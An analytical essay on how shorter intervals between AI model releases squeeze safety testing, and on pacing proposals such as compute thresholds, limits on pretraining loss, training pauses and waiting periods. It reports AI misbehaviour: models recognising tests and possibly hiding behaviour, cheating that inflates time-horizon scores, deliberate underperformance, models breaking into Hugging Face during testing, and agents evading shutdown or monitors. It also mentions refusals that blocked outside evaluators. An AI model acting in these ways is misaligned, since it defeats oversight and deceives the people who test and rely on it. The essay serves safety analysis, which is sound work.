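A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. Testers then have to work out whether the model detected the test, and make the next one harder to detect.

Anthropic looked inside Mythos Preview's network for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and found them in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, although the model often didn't mention the suspicion in its written reasoning. If testers threw those transcripts out, they would need to produce about 1.4 times as many to keep the same number. If the share rose to 90%, they would need ten times as many. Throwing them out could also distort the sample, because the most dangerous-looking situations may be the ones that arouse suspicion most often. Anthropic also tested a version of the model with this suspicion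 artificially suppressed, but staff have to design, run and interpret that extra experiment.

AI models appear to be getting better at detecting when they are being tested. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described a study in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task was obviously a trap. More computation helps little if every extra run uses the same unconvincing environment. Testers need better imitations of real work, which take time to build and may stop being effective once a model learns to recognise them.

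Cheating adds to the work in a similar way. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes if it marked cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted cheating as success. Seven months later, the choice mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon METR (2026) put at about 11 hours with cheating marked as failure, 71 hours with those attempts left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

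METR also gives a reason to distrust a test that finds little misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour if it occurred. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't tell which is true from a test just before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

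### Research that has to happen in sequence

Testing is only part of safety work. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes research that many people can do at once from research in which each idea depends on the one before. In his example, an imaginary project needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work, each of which takes 25 years because its steps must be done in order. The project therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people join it. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the project, even if all 900 person-years of divisible work get done in exchange.

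Soares puts observing current models' behaviour mostly in the first category, and developing a theory of how minds and optimisation work in the second. He adds that leading alignment researchers rarely speed one another up, because each tends to pursue a different idea. Critics reply that his examples come mainly from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often goes much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. More researchers can also make more independent attempts, one of which may lead to a shorter route.

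The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to happen in sequence. But the distinction helps to show what safety work loses when the interval between model generations gets shorter. A line of theoretical work doesn't start again when a new model appears, so it depends on the total time before AI becomes dangerous, however many generations fit into that time.

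Test results for one model, such as a measurement of its abilities or a finding that it doesn't deceive its users, are weak evidence about a much stronger successor. Testing software, monitoring systems and successful training methods can be reused. Anthropic expects to train later models with the methods that made Mythos Preview resist misuse. Written test scenarios can be reused only while models haven't been exposed to them, so Anthropic keeps much of its own collection private.

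Shorter intervals between models therefore leave less time for lasting research. Suppose one team does both this research and the testing, and spends 45 days testing each model. If a new model arrives every 180 days, the team has 135 days left for lasting research. If one arrives every 60 days, the team spends 135 of every 180 days on testing and has 45 left. Its time for lasting research falls by two thirds, though its size and speed haven't changed. A laboratory can hire separate teams, but if Soares is right about theory, new researchers won't fully replace the time of those already partway through a long line of work.

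### Which tasks can speed up

AI clearly speeds up at least one part of safety work, which is running tests. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model sets up a situation and plays the other people in it, and another scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures. The sessions can run in parallel. Stronger models also make better auditors. Mythos Preview was far more effective than earlier models at drawing out worrying behaviour, and its scenarios were more realistic. So some of the progress that shortens the time between models also helps to test them.

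Reading results has become faster as well. METR had GPT-5 look for cheating in 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It flagged 27, and people read those and confirmed 14, which meant reading 93% fewer transcripts than checking them all. The same monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, but only 79% of artificial examples in which a model planned to underperform on purpose. Finding the remaining fifth still requires more reading or a better monitor.

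Faster training mainly helps safety staff test repairs to a model. If a change to the training method takes three days to try instead of 12, they can test four possible repairs in the time one would have taken. They still have to understand the fault first, and then check that the model has stopped doing the wrong thing rather than learned to hide it.

Red-teaming is likely to speed up less. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents now complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to verify, but they are significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent will do. Attacking a laboratory's monitoring requires all three skills. Agents can build much of the software for such an exercise, but for now a skilled person will probably have to plan the attack.

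Anthropic has tried automating alignment research with AI agents that work to improve a score. On LessWrong, joanv objects that this helps only if the tests behind the score are watertight, and doubts that Anthropic's are. The NanoGPT speedrun shows how well agents can improve a single number. If that number is a flawed measure of safety, agents running thousands of cheap experiments may simply find and exploit the flaw sooner.

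We can use the illustrative 95 days to see how these differences might add up. Suppose automation and cheaper training make part of each step four times faster and leave the rest unchanged.

| Step | Days now | Days that can speed up | Days that can't | Days afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 45 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Repair | 30 | 10 | 20 | 23 |
| Retesting | 20 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 50 | 45 | 58 |

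The work now just fits into a 60-day interval. Even if the 50 days shrank to nothing, the other 45 would remain, so if AI also halved the interval to 30 days, the laboratory would again have to cut tests, overlap models or delay releases. The argument that safety work speeds up too is therefore strongest when most of the critical path consists of running tests and retraining, and weakest when it consists of judgement or waiting for rare faults. A laboratory could find out which steps take up most of its critical path by recording how long each one took for its last few models.

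Automation can speed up the tests that outside testers run, but it can't remove the delay while they wait for access to a model. Companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. He thinks this leads to short test periods and limited access.

### Before employees use the model

All these periods end at public release, but some harm could come earlier, while staff use an internal model that may be months ahead of the public one. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max focused on risks from further development because AI could speed up research dangerously, or copy itself and evade shutdown, before any launch. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that external release is no longer the important threshold, since a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. In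 July 2026, Axios reported that during safety testing, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small group of other agents without human knowledge or permission, but could not have protected the group against a determined effort to shut it down. METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for such risks than testing one model at its launch. But this assessment covered four weeks ending on 16 March and came out in May, and METR planned the next one for late 2026. Several generations of models can pass between assessments at that rate, which is one reason some people propose embedding evaluators inside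 laboratories or requiring waiting periods.

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside one day for checks before wide internal use, on top of its monitoring during training. Another 105 days passed before the general release of a similar model. Adding two weeks before general release would have lengthened that second period by 13%, but it would not have prevented the incidents that employees encountered in February and March. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour check for future models and to rehearse it on earlier snapshots, so that staff don't spend the day fixing their tests.

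## Comparing many small releases with a few large ones

Frequent releases leave a safety team less time for each check, but they may also make each check easier. If a new model differs only slightly from one that people have used for months, there is less to discover about it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made this case in April 2023, in a statement that Willison quotes. He worried that people make mistaken predictions about AI without noticing, and he thought they would notice sooner if each version had "early and frequent contact with reality". He also suggested that a company could make the steps very small by releasing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, one after another instead of making an occasional major upgrade.

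OpenAI's general policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, watch how people use and misuse it, and apply the lessons to the next one. Faults then tend to appear in a model that can do less damage than its successors, and testers can check their methods on a model similar to the one they need to judge.

Many small releases can give more warning of a growing danger than a few large ones. Suppose a harmful task takes 100 steps, and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task in 5% of attempts. At 98% per step the success rate is 13%, at 99% it is 37%, and at 99.5% it is 61%. A company that released all four models would see the danger growing while most attempts still failed. If it released only the first and last, the success rate would jump from 5% to 61% with no warning.

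Public use exposes some faults quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards altered the model's answers to questions about AI research without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises this and notes that by 11 June Anthropic had switched to a classifier, a filter like those it used for other sensitive subjects. People could object to this design decision as soon as they knew of it, but a rare fault in the model's own behaviour would take longer to find.

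### Time per unit of capability

Brockman's checkpoints would not make training any faster. The public would see more models, each a little better than the last, and capability would rise at the same speed as before. To tell this case from a real acceleration, we can divide the time between two models by the difference in their capability:

$$\text{time per point} = \frac{\text{days between two models}}{\text{points gained}}$$

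If releases come three times as often and each brings a third of the gain, the time it takes to gain a point stays the same. That time falls to a third if each release still brings the full gain.

Anthropic's AECI scores allow a rough comparison between 2024 and 2026. The earlier pair of models is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024 (reported that day in Goldman, 2024, *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up*), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic dates to 24 February 2025. The later pair is Fable 5, from June 2026, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. The September date in some coverage is therefore wrong, which also means that the pretraining loss of Anthropic's released models has fallen hardly any faster since April than before.

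| Models | Points gained | Days | Days per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5 | 249 | 24 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 9.5 | 153 | 16 |
| Internal models, August to November 2026 | 10.5 | about 90 | about 9 |

Each of the two public periods contains two upgrades. The Sonnet upgrades came about 125 days apart and added an average of 5.3 points each, while the Fable upgrades came about 77 days apart and added an average of 4.8. The intervals shrank by 39%, but the gains shrank by only 10%. If the time per point had stayed the same, each Fable upgrade would have added just 3.2 points. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Counting it as a separate upgrade would make the steps smaller and more frequent, but the Fable period would still average 16 days per point.

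The result depends heavily on where the periods begin and end. The October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 2.9 points in 124 days, or 43 days a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then added 7.6 points in 125 days, or 16 days a point, the same rate as in 2026. It was Anthropic's first reasoning model (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*), so much of that gain may come from a technique that Anthropic could introduce only once.

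The Fable period may also start too late, because partners had Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, in April. If Mythos Preview had been as capable as Fable 5, counting from April would give 20 to 23 days per point, close to the 2024 figure. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Some of the progress since April therefore came before June, and the true figure should be lower than 20 to 23 days.

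These two pairs of models give a ratio of about 1.5. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast, using many more models, including internal ones. The internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

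Time per point also shows how quickly safety results go out of date. Testing and repair took 95 days in the earlier example. In that time, the best model gains about four points at the 2024 pace, six at the pace of the Fable releases, and more than ten at the internal pace.

### What a point leaves out

Equal gains in score can bring different amounts of danger. A rise from 130 to 140 is the same size as a rise from 170 to 180, but a model might first become able to evade a monitor somewhere in the upper range. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also explains that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so two models can appear on one scale without having taken the same tests. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in the form available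 to the public.

Skills can also grow at very different rates from the overall score. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work without trying to give it many general skills. The step was small on AECI even though it was large in the skill most likely to speed up the next model.

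Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much that skill has already changed at Anthropic. If training computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (the square of two to three). Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so sustaining the faster pace takes a larger gain, perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. The estimate is rough, but it shows how a doubling of overall progress can correspond to a tenfold change in labour productivity.

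### How small steps add up

Suppose a laboratory does a full safety review only when a model scores at least five points higher than the previous one. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points and Fable 5.2 gained 4.8, so neither would get a full review, although together they gained 9.5. The laboratory could avoid this by comparing each model with the last one it had fully reviewed. People could not have relied on version numbers to notice such gains. The October 2024 update, worth 2.9 points, kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic later skipped "3.6" because users had already given the update that name.

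Gradual change also makes it hard to notice when a model crosses a threshold that a company set in advance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

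Anthropic has a similar threshold for the speed of progress. It would count progress as "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities advanced twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI was a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it might meet this condition imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranges from a factor of about 1.3 to 3, so the public data can't show whether the condition has been met.

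People who follow the subject closely can also miss a large change that builds up in small steps. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's document for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later document for Claude Haiku put it at about 1.7, and METR then found 1.9.

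### Old tests and fixed costs

A test result from a similar model is useful, but it becomes less reliable with each upgrade. If a safety conclusion has a 95% chance of still holding after each upgrade, and the upgrades are independent, it has about a 60% chance of holding after ten, even though each decision to reuse it would have looked reasonable.

Even a test that staff repeat for every model can become less informative. Anthropic ran an automated alignment audit on four models post-trained at about the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. The scores fall gradually from the smallest model to the largest, as one would hope if one model's results are a good guide to those of similar models. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so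 part of its better score may come from recognising the audit.

More releases also mean more work, even if capability rises no faster. Suppose each release takes a safety team 20 days of fixed work, such as writing documentation and setting up access for outside testers, plus five days for every point gained. A laboratory that gains 15 points a year in three releases needs 60 + 75 = 135 days of work. If it gains the same 15 points in nine releases, it needs 180 + 75 = 255 days, roughly every working day of the year. In both cases, the time per point is about 24 calendar days. The laboratory could skip most of the fixed work for small updates, but then it would need another way to notice when their gains add up to a large one.

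### Faults that give no warning

The 100-step task example assumed that a model tries the task whenever it can. A model pursuing a harmful goal of its own might wait until it expected to succeed. Testers would then see no attempts from the versions that would have succeeded 5% or 13% of the time, and adding more versions in between would not help.

A similar result can occur without a scheming model, because some dangers depend on two abilities at once. An AI agent that can break out of its sandbox but can't copy itself to another computer may do little harm, and staff may get used to fixing such incidents. A small improvement could then give the next version the missing ability. Small releases still help if testers measure each ability separately, but a count of past harm would be misleading.

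Safeguards also limit what people can learn from a released model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so ordinary users rarely noticed. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them on. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the weaker model was used every time. The safeguards probably prevented some harm, but they also meant that people learned least from public use of Fable 5 in the areas that worried them most.

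### Small public steps, large internal ones

Brockman's argument requires people to use each intermediate model, but a company may release only some of them. By spring 2026, Anthropic's frontier had been rising by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7, which the public could use, was 1.0 point above that trend by Anthropic's calculation. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners earlier, was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Someone who followed only general releases would have seen reassuringly steady progress.

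Model 2 shows that the same thing can happen with a specialised system that is never released to the public. If that system helps to build the next public one, society gets the results of a large step without any practice at handling it.

### When delay makes the next step larger

Supporters of frequent releases also argue that holding models back only stores up progress for a bigger jump later. Kaplan makes a related point about limits on pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), laboratories could use the extra time to find better ways to train, so the first model after the limit might benefit from everything they had learned while they waited.

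The size of the jump depends on how much progress continues during the delay. Suppose a laboratory normally gains five points in 80 days and delays its next model by six weeks.

| Share of progress that continues | Next step | Days between models | Days per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 points | 122 | 24 |
| Half | 6.3 points | 122 | 19 |
| All | 7.6 points | 122 | 16 |

If all progress continues during the delay, the step is 50% larger and the time per point is unchanged. From day 80 to day 122, the laboratory has a weaker model than it would have had without the delay. It then has a stronger one until day 160, when the original schedule would have produced a second model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that the delay's effect will be close to the last row. Progress might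 not stay steady, however. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. A laboratory that was waiting at the time could put them all into one model.

Even then, the delay can still help. A laboratory that needs 95 days to test and repair a model can finish before the next one arrives if releases are 122 days apart, but not if they are 80 days apart. In exchange, it has a larger change to examine afterwards. That seems a good trade if the current model has serious faults that its successor would inherit, but a poor one if the main danger is an ability that nobody has seen yet.

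Holding back a finished model, by contrast, makes the step larger only for people outside the company. If Anthropic's next Claude release is the internal model from November, the public will see a 6.9-point step up from Fable 5.2, larger than either earlier Fable upgrade. Anthropic's staff will have seen a step of only 4.5 points, from the September model. Outside testers could see the smaller step too if Anthropic let them examine each internal model when it was finished, even if it was never released.

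## Choosing rules and delays that add time

A laboratory that needs 95 days to test and repair each model, as in the earlier example, gets those days only if something delays the next model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that a measure can slow AI development only by cutting an input, such as training compute, experiments or labour, or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. Every current proposal leaves some inputs unrestricted, and a company can shift its effort to those.

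| Measure | What it slows | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties above a FLOP threshold | Large training runs, for as long as the duties take | Smaller runs and experiments |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Stronger base models | RL, and research into better pretraining |
| Delay to one pretraining run | One base model | RL, experiments and AI assistance |
| Pause of all frontier training | New base models and RL | Small experiments and service to customers |
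| Wait before a new model does research | Help from the newest model | Training, and research with the older model |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments and training | Service to customers and safety research |

### Thresholds in FLOP

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. A model trained with more compute than that counts as a frontier model, and its developer takes on safety duties. Such a rule is easy to apply because a developer knows before a training run starts whether it will cross the threshold, and nobody has to agree on how to measure capability.

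But the threshold stays fixed while training methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 3e26 FLOP to train today will take less than 1e26 in a little over seven months. Its developer could then train an equally capable model without triggering the duties.

Most Claude models of 2026 were already below the compute threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that the threshold can miss capable models. He said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company during testing, because they relied on the threshold alone. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable took more than 1e26 FLOP, the laws still cover Anthropic's strongest models but not the tier below.

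Anthropic called the 1e26 FLOP threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 1e25 FLOP for large developers. At the prices used earlier, the smallest training run that triggers the rules would then cost about $14 million instead of about $139 million. The lower threshold would cover the Opus 4 models, which Nesov estimates at 7e25 FLOP, and probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not DeepSeek-V3, whose final run used 3.3e24 FLOP.

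Lowering the compute threshold tenfold keeps equally capable models covered for about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or for a little over two years at the older estimate of 2.8-fold. After that, developers can train such models with less compute than the threshold. Lawmakers could lower it every year, but after two years of sixfold gains, the threshold needed to cover the same capabilities would be 2.8e23 FLOP, or about $390,000 worth of computing. Many universities and small companies could afford to exceed that. Limiting the duties to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, solves this problem but exempts any small company that builds a capable model cheaply.

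McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most rivals. If Anthropic trains more efficiently, more of its models fall between 1e25 and 1e26, where only the new rule would apply. He also wants regulators to look at what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, since neither depends on the size of a single run.

### Agreements that rely on counting chips

A domestic law can require companies to report their training runs. An international agreement also has to deal with governments or companies that hide them, usually by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN explains that one such proposal, Plan A, depends on this monitoring. Plan A would have developers publish improvements in training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Cheaper training weakens that reasoning, since smaller clusters that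 inspectors may not be watching could exploit the improvements too.

At 40% utilisation, one H100 chip performs about 1.3e22 FLOP in a year. A hidden project that trained for a year would need about 24,000 chips for a run of 3e26 FLOP, 8,000 for 1e26 and 800 for 1e25.

Nesov replies to backslashN that whether this is already a problem depends on how much computation a dangerous model takes. He guesses that a model as strong as Fable 5.0 still needs about 1e26 FLOP with the best new methods. If a model has to be stronger than that to be dangerous, inspectors who can find a cluster of 8,000 chips still have some margin. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that hidden projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

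Monitoring still works for a limited time as training needs less compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1e26 FLOP today and inspectors can find any cluster of more than 800 chips. Training methods would have to become ten times more efficient before a project could escape the inspectors, which would take about 15 months at the sixfold yearly rate. Slower research would lengthen that period. Keeping new methods secret would too, because a hidden project would have to run its own experiments, which can take far more compute than the final run. But secrecy would mean giving up the open publication that Plan A calls for.

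### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A better training method lowers the loss even if it uses few FLOP, so a limit on loss accounts for efficiency gains that a FLOP threshold misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks loss is a much better measure than compute for this reason but isn't sure it is the right one.

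Under the proposal, developers would not pass the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thinks existing alignment audits will become less reliable as loss enters the 0.68 to 0.70 range, where he expects new abilities. "We must establish a stopping point," he told *MIT Technology Review*, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

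Loss has other advantages as a warning sign. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do. It could also signal an ability that nobody has thought to test, and a laboratory can measure it before RL begins.

Developers can't yet compare their scores, though, because each tests on its own private code. If a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale had been applied to Anthropic's scores, it would have banned every Claude model back to Claude 1, which scored 0.313.

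Part of the gap between the two scales comes from how each company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each needs 1,000 bits to encode it. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 1 and 0.77 bits per token.

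Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that effect, and a shared test would remove the difference in text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build such a test fairly easily. They list the weaknesses Pachocki himself names: the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to tests people can act on, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. They consider only progress outside pretraining a serious problem. It is also the first of Anthropic's objections.

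### Kaplan's objections

A limit on loss can stop a weaker model before a stronger one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on AECI. Its o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149 because of its reinforcement learning. Kaplan uses these two models to make this point, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

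Kaplan next objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the training data in a different format from the test. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a worse number does the company almost no harm. But a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

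A few bad predictions are enough to raise a model's average loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of one half to a certain kind of token that makes up 1% of the test. Its developer then trains it to give those tokens a probability of 1 in 1,024. The loss on each rises from 1 bit to 10, so the average loss rises by 0.09 bits, even though the model predicts the other 99% exactly as before. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z.

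Auditors would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could catch subtler ones by reading the training code and data, then training the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. But sometimes it would be unclear whether a developer was cheating. A laboratory might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could raise its loss on the standard test as a side effect.

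Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push laboratories towards heavier RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". Laboratories could train a smaller, cheaper base model for much longer on tasks, or move some text prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and if the reward in one of them is wrong, heavy training on it can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing what people want. Faulty environments contributed to some of the alignment incidents Anthropic recently reported.

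Larsen and colleagues agree that RL is a large gap in the limit on loss. They think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for RL alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers. Such an AI could probably then build still stronger systems, even under the limit.

### Whether stronger base models are safer

Kaplan supports the last objection with the alignment audit described in the previous section. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. In Anthropic's experience over several generations, smarter base models also learn more general lessons from alignment training. If that is right, forcing laboratories to use weaker base models could make the finished models less safe.

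Kaplan calls the scores preliminary, and they don't test his argument directly. The audit compared different base models, not different amounts of RL, so it can't measure how much worse a model becomes when its developer makes up for a weak base with heavier RL, which is the danger he describes.

Pachocki is concerned that stronger base models are harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan acknowledges all this but replies that the AI systems used as monitors improve along with base models.

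The two companies worry about different failures. A model with a weak base and heavy RL may be more likely to pursue a high score by harmful means, while a model with a strong base may be better at hiding what it does. A limit on loss reduces the risk of hidden misbehaviour but may increase the risk of harmful score-seeking. To compare these risks, a laboratory could give several base models a small and a large amount of RL, then measure both misbehaviour and how much of it monitors catch. Until then, Kaplan's claim that capping pretraining alone is riskier rests mainly on Anthropic's experience with faulty environments.

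### Pausing or postponing training

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause gave staff 11 days to deal with a known fault while the models that had it were not running. It stopped reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the company had no obvious way to keep improving those models in the meantime. Chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the company did this "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

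Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks covers only pretraining. Research continues, and RL on existing base models can continue too. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained the next generation. The extra time is mainly for improving the new model's alignment and better protecting its weights. No incident prompted the decision.

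Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Lifland thinks the true figure is only slightly higher.

The estimate is low because most research continues during the delay. Researchers keep developing better methods, and the postponed run can use them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, methods get about 23% better in six weeks, so the later run achieves as much as an earlier run with 23% more FLOP. Researchers lose only the help the new model would have given them during those weeks. The estimated two to three days is 5 to 7% of 42 days, which is roughly what one would expect if going without the new model made research 5 to 7% slower for six weeks and had no other effect.

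In the AI Futures Project's model, pretraining is a minor bottleneck, so making it faster would bring dangerous capabilities forward by very little. This result follows largely from the model's assumption that research can continue without the new base model, so it is not independent evidence about Anthropic. If the whole laboratory had to wait for each pretraining run, a six-week delay would set progress back six weeks. A delay would also matter more if RL on existing base models were running into steeply diminishing returns, as Davidson and Houlden think it may be. Much of OpenAI's recent progress seems to have come from better base models, which is another reason to doubt that pretraining is a minor bottleneck.

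The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's other actions. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This shift takes labour away from the research that the model assumes will continue, and could matter more than the delay.

A delay can be useful to safety staff even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's security team gets 42 extra days to prepare before there are new weights to steal. Those days help with any work that has to be finished before a run begins, but a long line of alignment research gains only two or three days, because the time it has depends on when AI becomes dangerous.

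### Waiting before a model does research

Amodei's proposed legislation would slow the use of new models instead of their training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

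Under the proposal, safety researchers could use the new model immediately to write tests or look for faults in its own training, while capabilities researchers still had to use its predecessor. Few measures slow capabilities work and also help safety work. Keeping safety and capabilities work separate would take care, though, because better software for running experiments can help both.

Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reaction. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the pace of research depends entirely on AI assistance, which gets twice as good every D days. With a wait of w days, researchers always use the AI of w days ago, so their speed, compared with what the newest AI would allow, is

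$$2^{-w/D}$$

| Time for AI assistance to double | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 3% slower | 11% slower | 16% slower |
| 180 days | 5% | 21% | 29% |
| 60 days | 15% | 50% | 65% |
| 30 days | 28% | 75% | 88% |

The wait has little effect while progress is slow, but a large effect if progress becomes very fast. People still do much of the research, so for now the real effect is smaller than the table shows.

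Two analyses use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the wait would postpone particular milestones. Lifland estimated the delays to full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work, while Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait | Automated AI research | Automated white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
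| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
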